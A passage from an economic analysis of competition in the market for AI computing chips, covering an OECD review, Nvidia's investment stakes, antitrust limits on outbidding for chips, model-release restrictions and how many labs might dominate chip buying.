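The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reviewed competition in AI computing in 2025. It found few suppliers at each stage of production, high barriers to entry, and a growing number of companies that own stakes in their customers or operate at several stages. It warned that a powerful company could bundle products to exclude competitors, or avoid merger review by hiring a rival's staff or forming a partnership instead of buying the rival. Sellers may also collude where products become standardised and few competitors remain.

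By July 2026 Nvidia held $99 billion of stakes in private companies and infrastructure financiers, up from $22 billion in January. It has also agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website where developers share open-weight models. Regulators could ask whether Nvidia would favour companies it partly owns when chips are scarce, or use the website to steer developers towards its hardware. The OECD recommends examining such links between stages of production, and says authorities could also support public computing resources and open-source technology.

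Merger control can widen the market by keeping the number of sellers from falling, and public compute can widen it by giving researchers access to chips they couldn't otherwise afford. But competition law does little to stop a lab from acquiring most of the chips by paying more. In a 2007 case about a sawmill that a competitor had outbid for logs, the US Supreme Court ruled that high bids are unlawful only if the bidder loses money on what it makes from them and is likely to recover the loss later. If a lab earned several times what it paid for its chips, its bids would clearly be lawful under that test. OECD countries had also taken little enforcement action in this field by 2025.

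### Limits on releasing models

Restrictions on releasing the strongest models reduce what the leading labs can bid for chips. The lab in the earlier example earned $50 million per serving megawatt and $20 million per megawatt overall. If it had to hold back its best model and earned only $30 million per serving megawatt, it would earn $12 million per megawatt overall. It could still pay ordinary rents but could no longer outbid others from its own revenue.

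Dylan Patel says the regulation the labs advocate slows them more than it slows the Chinese developers of open-weight models. If so, the regulation widens the set of chip buyers. Rules that also kept strong open-weight models off the market would reduce the number of chip buyers among companies that run those models. Even if a lab couldn't sell a model, investors might keep paying for its chips if the model sped up the lab's research.

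### One buyer, a few buyers or many

Suppose increasing returns let the leading labs pay $50 million a year for a megawatt of computing capacity that earns other users $15 million. Nvidia could reserve chips for neoclouds, the smaller companies that rent out computing power, but a neocloud would make $35 million more per megawatt by renting to a lab. More companies would own chips, but the leading labs would still use them unless Nvidia restricted who could rent them. A government that reserved 200 megawatts for domestic users instead of renting the capacity to the labs would give up $7 billion a year.

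Nvidia would still have a strong reason to keep a single lab from becoming its only customer. If that lab could negotiate prices that cut Nvidia's gross profit by a quarter, Nvidia would lose about $87 billion a year at its October 2026 rate. It might sell to other labs at a lower price to keep them in business. But three or four labs bidding against one another would protect it nearly as well as thousands of small customers. Under strongly increasing returns, sellers could probably prevent a monopoly but not a market dominated by a few labs.

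If returns diminish instead, lenders can keep chips among fewer buyers than they would reach if they went to whoever would pay most, though probably not for long. Start-ups can't outbid a lab for chips it has already leased for five years. But a lab with more capacity than it can use well gains by subletting some, and Nvidia's guarantees let neoclouds build data centers for smaller tenants.

Governments can exclude buyers for as long as they enforce the rules, however much those buyers would pay. If returns to compute diminish, Chinese labs might value another Nvidia chip more than any American lab does, because they have so few. They could still have no legal way to rent one.
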